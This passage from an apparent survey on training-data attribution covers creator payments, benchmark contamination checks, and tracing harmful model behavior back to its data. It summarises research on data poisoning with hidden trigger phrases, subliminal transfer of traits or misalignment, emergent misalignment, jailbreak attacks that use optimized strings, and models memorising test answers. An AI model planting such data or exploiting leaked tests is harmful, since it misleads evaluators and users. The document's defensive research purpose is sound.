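The repeated story about the pump shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose a developer sets aside one dollar for the chatbot's answer, and any one of the forty-one texts would have been enough for the model to learn the fact. Removing a single text changes nothing, so a measure based on removing one text at a time pays everyone zero. The Shapley value divides the dollar equally:

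payment per text = $1 / 41 ≈ 2.4 cents

The *Courier*, whose reporter uncovered the story, would get the same payment as each site that rewrote it. Under the formula, a site could also earn more by publishing more rewrites. If one of those sites published nine more, there would be fifty texts, ten of them from that site, so its payment would rise to 20 cents and the *Courier*'s would fall to 2 cents.

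Even a measure that everyone accepted would be hard to calculate reliably. Influence varies with the order of the training data and the random seed, so payments could depend on how the developer shuffled its data. Fast estimates are too rough to base payments on, and accurate ones take too much computation to run for every answer. Outsiders could not check the payments without the training corpus and the model's saved states. Measuring the effect of whole archives rather than single articles would average out some of the noise, but the rewrites would still distort the shares.

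Wührl and colleagues propose that creators, users and the companies that connect them negotiate what deserves attribution and how to provide it for each kind of use, then test whether the result serves their goals. They point out that a blanket license, which covers a whole collection of works for one fee, can meet some financial goals without tracing individual outputs. Collecting societies like GEMA have long divided such fees among their members by agreed rules. The rules may be crude, but members know them in advance and can vote to change them. A blanket license would do less for creators who want recognition, because that requires readers to see their names.

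Negotiated shares depend on bargaining power, and many creators have little of it. Szpunar believes his reading of the law leaves publishers in a strong position, because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, disputes this because, as the opinion notes, Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot. A publisher that blocks them may lose search traffic, while Google can answer from another newspaper's article. Schrepel counts 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source.

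The objection is convincing for a single newspaper like the *Courier*, which no chatbot needs. A society that negotiated for hundreds of newspapers could threaten to withhold much more. Wührl and colleagues cite researchers who call for creators to bargain collectively. According to Schrepel, Szpunar himself accepts that a set tariff may work better than individual deals when the deals would cost too much to negotiate.

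A chatbot service can log every article it fetches at run time and pay a fixed amount for each, provided that publishers or their auditors can inspect the logs. Nobody has to estimate an article's influence to work out the payment.

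## Checking whether test questions were in the training data

People who write tests for models worry that the questions will end up in the training data. Once a model has trained on them, its score no longer shows how well it would do on new questions.

These tests, called benchmarks, are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Companies quote the scores when they launch a model, and some use them in safety decisions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes tracking progress in coding as an important part of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. A leaked test of a dangerous skill makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which at least errs on the side of caution, but a leaked test of truthfulness makes it look too trustworthy.

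Developers are best placed to check whether test questions were in the training data, but Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, looked at 30 models and found no public figures on this overlap for most of them.

### Searching the corpus for the questions

An auditor who has the training corpus can search it for the questions. The usual method splits a question into all its runs of n consecutive words and calculates

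overlap = runs that occur in the corpus / all runs in the question

OpenAI looked for matching runs of 13 words when it checked GPT-3, and 13 is still a common choice. Much shorter runs match stock phrases, while much longer ones miss a question after a small edit. Small edits can break 13-word matches too. A 30-word question has 18 such runs. Changing the fifteenth word leaves five of them intact, an overlap of 28 percent, and changing the tenth and twentieth words leaves none.

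Whether a text counts as unseen also depends on the overlap threshold. For OLMo-Detect, Shi and colleagues accepted a text as unseen only if its overlap was below 20 percent, while an earlier dataset allowed up to 80 percent. The question with one changed word would count as unseen only under the looser threshold.

High overlap between a test and the training data can be harmless. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of SQuAD, a reading test with passages from Wikipedia. Any corpus that includes Wikipedia contains those passages, but not necessarily the questions or answers.

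Translated and reworded questions share few long strings of text with the original, so this search misses nearly all of them. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such questions in all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1 percent of its pretraining data. They used embeddings to find the training texts closest in meaning to each test question. A language model then judged whether learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test question. They found a match for 76 percent of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The best published filter, GPT-4's search for shared strings of 50 characters, would have removed 6.5 percent of the CodeForces matches and 0.3 percent of the MBPP matches.

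A match can occur without a leak. For example, one MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Programmers write such functions all the time, so finding one in a corpus is not evidence that the test leaked. But the same study also found a definite leak. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Ai2 had reported scores. Ai2 has since fixed the error.

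### The shuffled-order test

An outsider with access to a model's log-probabilities can use a test that Oren and colleagues introduced in 2023, which relies on the order of the questions in the published file. If that order is arbitrary, there is no reason for a model to assign it a higher probability than any other order, unless the model was trained on the file and learned which question follows which.

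1. The tester joins the questions in their published order and computes the log-probability of the whole text.
2. The tester shuffles the questions 99 times and computes the log-probability of each version.
3. The tester ranks all 100 versions. As with planted marks, the published order's place divided by the number of versions is the p-value, so an order that beats all 99 shuffles gives p = 1/100.

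A p-value of one in a million would take almost a million shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also cut the file into blocks, compare each block's published order with the average of its shuffles, and use a t-test to check whether the published order tends to score higher. To try this out, they trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, each inserted between 1 and 100 times. The block version gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁰ for every test set with ten or more copies. It missed all three test sets inserted once, and could detect contamination only from around four copies.

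The researchers then tested five public models for contamination on eight benchmarks and found little. The clearest result was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral 7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Across nearly 40 tests, chance alone would produce at least one value that low about 4 percent of the time, and the researchers treat the result as borderline.

The test gives false alarms if the published order is not arbitrary. Oren and colleagues left out 14 of the 57 files in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, because the test flagged models that could not have trained on them. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the method and reported that several small chat models were contaminated with benchmarks including XQuAD. XQuAD has several questions about each passage, and a model may assign a higher probability to an order that keeps them together even if it has never seen the file, so the XQuAD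 result could be a false alarm. Benchmark authors can prevent this by shuffling their questions before publication. The test also misses reworded questions and reordered copies.

### Testing through the model's answers

A tester with only chat access can write new questions of the same kind and compare the model's scores on the old and new questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compared scores on 89 programming tasks with scores on versions that had different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8 percent on the original tasks to 62.5 percent on the modified ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent.

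The modified tasks may simply be harder. A model that cannot have seen the originals would show by how much:

inflation ≈ (old score − new score) for the suspected model − (old score − new score) for the clean model

The study had no clean model, and similar drops in models from two companies fit either explanation. Scores on small sets of questions also vary by chance. For a model that gets 80 percent right, the score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 4 points, so a gap of 11 points between its scores on two such sets could still be due to chance.

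Another approach is to check whether a model's output includes details that the question doesn't supply. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test for agents, asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave the exact range of notes that the hidden tests allow for each of the four voices. The task doesn't mention ranges, but music textbooks do, so this example alone is weak evidence. While working, the model also stated possible hidden rules in nine of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi K3, though a better model might also guess better. An earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker, which the paper repeats in part, is more convincing. They edited a task to contradict one of the hidden rules, and Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule.

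The strongest evidence in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* comes from base models, which have not yet gone through post-training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers. It also reproduced the misspelling "examble" from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. It wrote out 96 percent of HumanEval with the reference solutions, compared with 9 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

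### How much a leak raises the score

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models, with 34 to 344 million weights, on web text plus up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about the same as models trained without the test. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the models solved practically none, so they had memorized the solutions. Training on more fresh text weakened the effect of the copies.

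The effect of a leak can return after it has faded, however. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pretraining of four models, with 0.5 to 4 billion weights, on 25 billion tokens. They put five copies of MBPP and of GSM8K, a test of school math, into the first 2 billion tokens. The models' scores rose sharply, then fell back almost to those of models trained without the copies. After post-training on clean data, the contaminated models were ahead again, mostly by 2 to 4 points. They were ahead only on the leaked tests after supervised fine-tuning, but after reinforcement learning they also did somewhat better on similar tests that had not leaked. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the error margins don't cover variation between training runs, but nearly all the comparisons go in the same direction. *Train Once,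 Answer All* (2025) also found that models forget much of a leak during further training, although the effect of 144 repetitions was still measurable.

Training on reworded test questions can also raise scores. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, on 10,000 examples. In one version, 500 of the examples were rewordings of half the questions in MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles. Compared with fine-tuning without the rewordings, scores rose by 13 to 17 points on that half and by 10 to 11 points on the other half, which the models had not seen in any form. The models had apparently learned how to solve the type of question they were trained on, unlike the much smaller models in the MATH study.

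Spiesberger and colleagues call this amount of contamination realistic because it matches the rate they estimated for MBPP, four rewordings of each question per 10,000 examples. That rate is too high for most tests, since MBPP consists of everyday code. They found no rewordings of MuSR, for example, in Olmo 3's data. In another experiment, training on rewordings of ZebraLogic puzzles hardly raised the score and sometimes lowered it.

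### Scores withdrawn in 2026

In 2026, a German consortium withdrew some of its results for its model, Soofi S, after outsiders examined its training data. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) describe the error in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. One of the training datasets was meant to contain paraphrases of only the training questions from 25 benchmarks. Shortly after the release, people examining the dataset found paraphrased questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, in English and in machine-translated German. GPQA has no training questions, but its publishers had stored the test under the default label "train", and the consortium's software relied on that label.

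The team had watched the scores during training and noticed nothing unusual. The score on GPQA's hardest part rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4, while the HumanEval score rose by 18.3 points. The researchers removed GPQA from all their results and recalculated the averages for every model in the comparison. They also found that the same mistake had let three other tests into the training data, including TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. They now check every dataset against a list of approved parts, which would have prevented the leak. They also search for overlapping word sequences, which would probably have missed the paraphrases.

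In February, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. It used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's ID, wrote out the exact change that fixed the bug. The models could have learned the fixes from the projects' public code rather than from the benchmark, but either source would have given them the answers before the test.

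OpenAI's second reason was that, of 138 problems an earlier model often failed, 59.4 percent had serious flaws, such as tests that required a function name not given in the task. These flaws increase the advantage a model gets from contamination, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass where a correct but different solution fails. OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination had added.

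### Present, memorized or inflated

A search can show that a question was in the corpus, and extraction can show that the model memorized the answer, but neither measures how much this raised the model's score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recalculates scores by marking as wrong every question that a model reproduced. Over 20 benchmarks, this lowers ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's average from 85.2 to 68.6 and moves it from first to last among four models. The drop doesn't estimate how much memorization raised the score, because the model might have solved many of those questions anyway. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's figures, shows how the model did on the questions it did not reproduce.

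| Benchmark | Share written out with answers | Score | Score with those counted as wrong | Score on the remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100 |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6 | 14.2 | about 97 |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2 | 17.2 | about 86 |

If the remaining GSM8K questions were as hard as the leaked ones and new to the model, the leak added about 5 points to its score, not the 74 that *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* subtracts. But they were probably not new, because a corpus that contained 80 percent of the test most likely contained the rest. Measuring how much the leak raised the score would require fresh questions or a model trained without the test.

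A question can also be in the corpus without its answer, or appear too rarely for the model to remember it. In experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, training on a single copy of MATH led the models to assign the test's text a higher probability but did not raise their scores. The second half of MuSR shows that a score can also rise on questions that were never in the corpus.

### Keeping tests out of the corpus

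A canary string is a long random code that a benchmark's author puts into every file of the test so that developers can recognize those files and exclude them from training data. OpenAI recommends filtering strictly for such strings and putting a password on the files. Canary strings work only if developers cooperate, and only for copies that still contain the string. Paraphrasing the questions, as the Soofi team did, normally removes it. If a model can recite the string, some file containing it was in the training data, but that file could be a web page about the benchmark without any of the questions.

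Keeping the questions private gives better protection, but to test a closed model, the tester has to send them to the developer's servers, which may store them. Outsiders also cannot check private questions for mistakes like those in SWE-bench Verified. A tester could publish a hash of the questions at the start and release the questions once the test is retired, so that others can at least check them afterwards.

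The third option is to use only questions written after a model's training data ended, although developers' published cutoff dates are not always reliable. New questions may be harder or easier than old ones, so testers should compare models on the same batch. Each batch is useful only until developers train on it. An agent with web search may look up the answers during the test. This is retrieval rather than contamination, but the tester still has to block it or check the logs.

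In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every public ranking include the results of leak checks and a second score on a cleaner subset of the questions. This works when few questions have leaked, but for ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base on HumanEval, the second score would be based on only six problems.

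## Tracing harmful behavior to the data that taught it

Training data can inflate a model's test scores by including leaked questions, and it can also make the model behave worse. Suppose a chatbot on the Tarn Valley water board's website tells a resident to clean a water filter with bleach and vinegar, which together give off chlorine gas. The developer, and perhaps a regulator, will want to know which data led the model to give such advice and whether removing that data would help.

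This is a question about influence, but it is easier than the one the *Courier*'s editor asked about her article. Developers only need to find a group of examples whose removal makes the behavior rarer, not the effect of a single document. For fine-tuning data, it is often practical to test this by retraining the model without those examples.

### The remove-and-retrain test

The 2026 studies mostly follow the same procedure:

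1. Define the behavior, either by collecting bad answers or by finding a direction in the model's internal activity that goes with it.
2. Score every training example by how strongly it seems to push the model toward the behavior.
3. Read the highest-scoring examples.
4. Retrain the model without them and measure how often it still misbehaves.
5. Retrain again without the same number of random examples, and once more without the examples that a cheap text classifier rates as most harmful.

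Step 5 is easy to skip, but the result means little without its comparisons. Removing data at random can also make a behavior rarer, because the model is trained on fewer bad examples. And if a classifier that uses only the text works just as well, influence scores are unnecessary.

A single bad answer is a poor definition of a behavior because it can also mention unrelated topics. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and free speech laws. Standard influence functions linked this answer mainly to training examples on topics like legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

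Using a direction avoids this problem. As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, a. One can average these lists over many malicious responses and subtract the average over ordinary ones. The difference, v, is a direction that stands for malice. The simplest score for a training example is how far its own activity points that way:

vector filter = v · a(example)

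A malicious example scores high even if the model already answers like that, in which case training on it would change little. A second score therefore subtracts the activity for the response the model would have given anyway:

projection difference = v · [a(training response) − a(model's own response)]

The full method, Concept Influence, uses the influence formula but replaces the gradient of the output with the gradient of the activity along v. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 142 with the projection difference and 57 with the vector filter.

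### Narrow training, broad misbehavior

Much of this research is about emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code or incorrect medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated topics. For example, it may give sinister answers when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether all the bad examples contribute equally. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice and asked it 44 questions, mostly about other things. Another model judged about 45 percent of the answers to be misaligned. The researchers then removed a fifth of the examples, chosen in different ways, and did 12 training runs for each way of choosing.

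| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential, by EK-FAC | about 40% |
| Least influential, by EK-FAC | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, by the WildGuard classifier | about 45% |
| Least harmful, by WildGuard | about 47% |

The scores contain information that the classifier misses. But a drop from 45 to 40 percent is almost useless as a repair, because every example in the set is bad advice and the developer should discard all of it. Training on only the least influential examples still produced a misaligned model. Paulo and colleagues also found that the influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by such traits worked less well than selecting them by influence.

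In practice, bad examples are usually mixed with good ones, and the classifier does much better on such mixtures. When half the advice was good, WildGuard picked out the bad half with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. The paper is inconsistent about which of the two methods then reduced misalignment more.

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee ran a similar test with clearer results. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, fine-tuned a model on the mixture, and used each method to remove the 6,000 examples it ranked worst.

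| Method | Risky examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Shift in internal activity | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe (a learned direction) | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each text | 5,837 | 0.0% |

EK-FAC needs the most compute of the methods here, but removing the texts it picked worked barely better than removing texts at random. Removing the texts that a language model flagged after reading them eliminated the problem. The developer of the water board's chatbot should therefore start by having a language model read the fine-tuning data and flag dangerous household tips.

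Kowal and colleagues got better results from influence methods. Concept Influence did best on all four of their datasets, each of which was half harmless and half misaligned. The vector filter was competitive on medical advice and offensive opinions, but sometimes failed completely on wrong math solutions, where the training data had little in common with the malice they were measuring.

The vector filter, which needs less computation, worked best on real data. Training a model on OASST1, a public set of conversations written by volunteers, raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale of 100. Training only on the 5 percent of examples that the filter rated safest produced the same score for following instructions and an evil score of 0.8. Both evil scores are so low that the practical benefit is small. The more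 striking result is that the model followed instructions equally well without the other 95 percent of the data.

### Harm from data that looks harmless

Reading the data helps less when nothing in it looks bad. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can weaken a model's refusals. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tried to find the examples responsible. They simplified LoRIF by dropping the curvature and computing gradients only for the last four blocks of layers. With a small model, they could process all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight GPUs. They removed the 20 percent whose gradients were most similar to those of 43,469 known unsafe responses, and called the remainder SafeTulu.

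To test the retrained models, they added a computer-optimized string of characters to harmful requests and measured how often the models complied. The table shows these rates as percentages, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | All data | Random fifth removed | Fifth removed by a language model judge | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
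| OLMo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

The paper's figure of 22 percent is the relative drop in the attack's success rate against Qwen, from 47.7 to 37.0 percent. The improvement is partial, since the attack still succeeds more than a third of the time. SafeTulu did best on all four models, with little loss of ability, and also did best against a second attack, which leads the model toward the harmful request over several turns. For the largest model, removing data at random achieved almost half of the reduction.

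The judge was a weak baseline. It removed between 15.4 and 15.6 percent of each of three different math collections, as one would expect if it detected nothing wrong in any of them and chose more or less arbitrarily. A fairer test would compare the gradient method with removing the texts most similar in wording or topic to the unsafe responses. Topic may well explain part of the result, because the gradient method removed about 40 percent of two collections of safety training examples, including at least one plain refusal. The researchers also noticed that it often removed failed program runs and simple word problems. They call these patterns suggestive, but they did not check them by removing only those examples and retraining.

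Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traces a harmful behavior that OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, learned during preference training without anyone intending it. Each example in this training has a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected one, and the model learns to favor responses like the accepted one. Before this stage, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it still refused the plain request but often complied if the user added a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

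Xiao and Aranguri took 150 prompts that the earlier version refused and the later version answered. For each prompt, they subtracted the internal activity for the refusal from that for the answer, then averaged the differences to get a direction. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they subtracted the activity for the rejected response from that for the accepted one. Pairs whose difference pointed in the same direction got high scores. In the top five pairs, the accepted response complied with a crude or sexual request and the rejected one refused.

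Retraining without the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs reduced harmful answers by 63 percent. Keeping those pairs but swapping their "accepted" and "rejected" labels reduced harmful answers by 78 percent, though math performance fell slightly. Once the direction was known, using it to score the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language model judge. The direction worked best when 30,000 pairs were removed, but the two more expensive methods worked better for the smallest removal.

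All of this depends on someone noticing the behavior first. Goodfire also tried comparing random user prompts with random training pairs and grouping those with similar directions. One group consisted of harmful requests that the model had started to comply with, which suggests that developers could find some problems this way before users do.

### When removing the data changes nothing

Rosser and Lee ran their financial advice experiment only to check that their tools worked. In their main experiment, they studied seven habits that OLMo 3 shows after fine-tuning, including using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They fine-tuned the model on 25,000 examples, removed the 10 or 25 percent that each method identified as causing a habit, and retrained it.

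For most habits, no method of choosing which examples to remove reliably worked better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2 percent of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", but the model kept producing such phrases after the researchers removed 10 percent of the data to prevent this. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not make the model use bold type in fewer answers. Refusal was the one clear exception. Removing the examples identified as causing it made refusals rarer, and adding such examples to a model trained only on programming problems brought refusals back.

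Most of the habits also appeared in models fine-tuned only on programming or only on reasoning problems. The researchers' best guess is that earlier training had already taught the model to imitate a typical chatbot, and that almost any fine-tuning data brings out the whole character. If so, the habits come from the earlier data, which is much larger and more expensive to retrain on. The researchers trained only a small add-on to the model, using about 1 percent of the usual data, so full fine-tuning might give more specific results.

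### Poisoned documents and hidden traits

Someone who plants harmful data will try to make it hard to find. In *Poisoning attacks on LLMs require a near-constant number of poison samples* (2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere reported that a few hundred poisoned documents can compromise a model. Reddy and colleagues note that this number hardly grows with the size of the dataset, so a developer can't dilute the poison by adding clean data.

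If an attacker had poisoned 300 of OLMo 2's 3.2 billion training documents, a filter that wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of clean documents would raise 3.2 million false alarms, making the poisoned ones hard to find. Tracing backward from the misbehavior is much easier, provided that someone has seen it. If an odd phrase makes the model misbehave, an exact search of the corpus should find the documents that contain that phrase. But an attacker can choose a phrase that no tester would think to type, and then there is no bad output to trace.

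With subliminal learning, the data may contain nothing to search for. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025: a model can pass on a trait, such as a preference for an animal or even misalignment, through training data that never mentions it, such as lists of numbers. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, describe a version that uses ordinary text. A teacher model gets a hidden instruction to hold some view and then answers unrelated questions. Software deletes every answer that mentions or hints at the view, and a student model trains on the rest. Another version starts with an existing dataset and computes for each response

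score = log p(response | prompt and hidden instruction) − log p(response | prompt)

It keeps only the highest-scoring responses. Each is just slightly more typical of a model with that view, but together they can shift the student toward it. Someone who already suspected a particular trait could use the same formula to look for it.

Ye and colleagues used these two methods and two kinds of automated search to produce 6,575 small datasets of about 150 examples each, all of which have an unexpected side effect on models trained on them. One consists of everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. Seventy-two percent of the datasets had the intended effect on all five other models the researchers tried, but the effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained the models again.

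In such cases, tracing the behavior to a dataset makes more sense than tracing it to an example. Scores for 150 bland examples may be too small to stand out, but retraining without the whole dataset would reveal the effect. The developer has to keep the datasets separate and know which model generated each one.

### Behavior learned from rewards

In GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each prompt, and a reward function scores them. Training then makes an attempt more or less probable according to its advantage:

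advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four attempts earn 0, 0, 0 and 8, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 3.46. The last attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If all four earn the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested whether attribution can find the attempts that taught a behavior. Nautiyal first showed a model with 1.5 billion weights a few examples that answered the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". During the first 200 of 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, some attempts containing "QZXBT" earned a large bonus. An earlier, very similar experiment had shown that rewarded attempts like these help cause the behavior. Retraining without them made it 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while removing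 random attempts made no difference.

The attribution methods were mostly detecting when the model was learning anything at all. They ranked the rewarded attempts four to five times better than chance, but sorting the training steps by gradient size, which uses no information about the behavior, did about as well and beat every attribution method in two of three runs. The bonus had created differences in reward within groups, and only groups with such differences change the weights. Rankings of individual answers were unstable. For the same saved model, the AUC was 0.624 on one set of answers and 0.526 on another.

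This is one small model with one artificial behavior, so other methods may do better. Reinforcement learning also poses a problem in principle, because removing an early attempt changes the model, which then makes different attempts for the rest of the run. Removing an example from a fixed dataset leaves the other examples unchanged. An overseer usually needs to know which reward encouraged the behavior, and the developer can test that by changing the reward and training again. To do so, the developer has to keep the reward rules and the attempts themselves. Nautiyal's logs contained only hashes of the attempts, so the ranking of individual answers had to use newly generated ones.

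### Responsibility after a trace

The most obvious use of a trace is to guide a repair. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, Anthropic found that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to adversarial agents had contributed to dishonesty, so it left that training out of Opus 4.8. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* reports that honesty improved but that the new model was somewhat worse at resisting prompt injections (instructions hidden in material a model reads), probably because that training was omitted. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* mentions another case, from 2025, in which Anthropic found that certain datasets had caused Claude to make up information taken from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI.

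A trace can also help to show negligence, which roughly means failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. If the water board's chatbot learned its advice from examples that openly recommend mixing bleach and vinegar, someone should have read them. The case is much weaker if the data looked harmless. Ye and colleagues asked 21 machine-learning researchers to read some of their datasets and choose the side effect from a list of eight. The researchers were right 63 percent of the time; guessing would have scored 50 percent because many datasets had several side effects. A leading language model was right 86 percent of the time. A developer can hardly be blamed for missing what experts also miss, but that excuse will weaken as automated checks become cheap. It also doesn't cover a developer that failed to test the finished model, or that found the cause and kept selling the model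 unchanged.

Dividing responsibility among several parties is harder. Twenty language models had written the responses in OLMo 2's preference data, and Goodfire found that leaving out the data from the worst four reduced the harmful behavior by 84 percent. This suggests that the suppliers of the text were mostly to blame. Swapping the labels on 30,000 pairs, without changing the responses, reduced the behavior by 78 percent, which suggests that whoever decided which responses to accept was also to blame. These figures show how much each change would have helped. They can't be shares of the blame, because they add up to more than 100 percent.

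The same data can also affect different models differently. Paulo and colleagues compared influence scores across models and found correlations mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and sometimes negative correlations for career and education advice. A supplier whose data is blamed for one model's behavior could therefore truthfully reply that the same data caused no trouble for its other customers.

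Suppose the developer traces the chatbot's advice to a set of household tips that it bought from a supplier. The trace would not show whether the supplier sold the tips as checked by experts or as unchecked, whether the developer tested the model for dangerous advice or skipped the test to save time, or whether the water board ignored a warning not to use the chatbot for safety questions. A court would have to decide who was responsible from contracts, test reports and warnings.

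The developer also has an interest in blaming the supplier, and it usually controls both the data and the retraining. A signed record of the dataset would let the supplier confirm that the tips are the ones it delivered. A regulator with the power to demand information should ask for the results of retraining the model without the tips and, for comparison, without the same amount of randomly chosen data.
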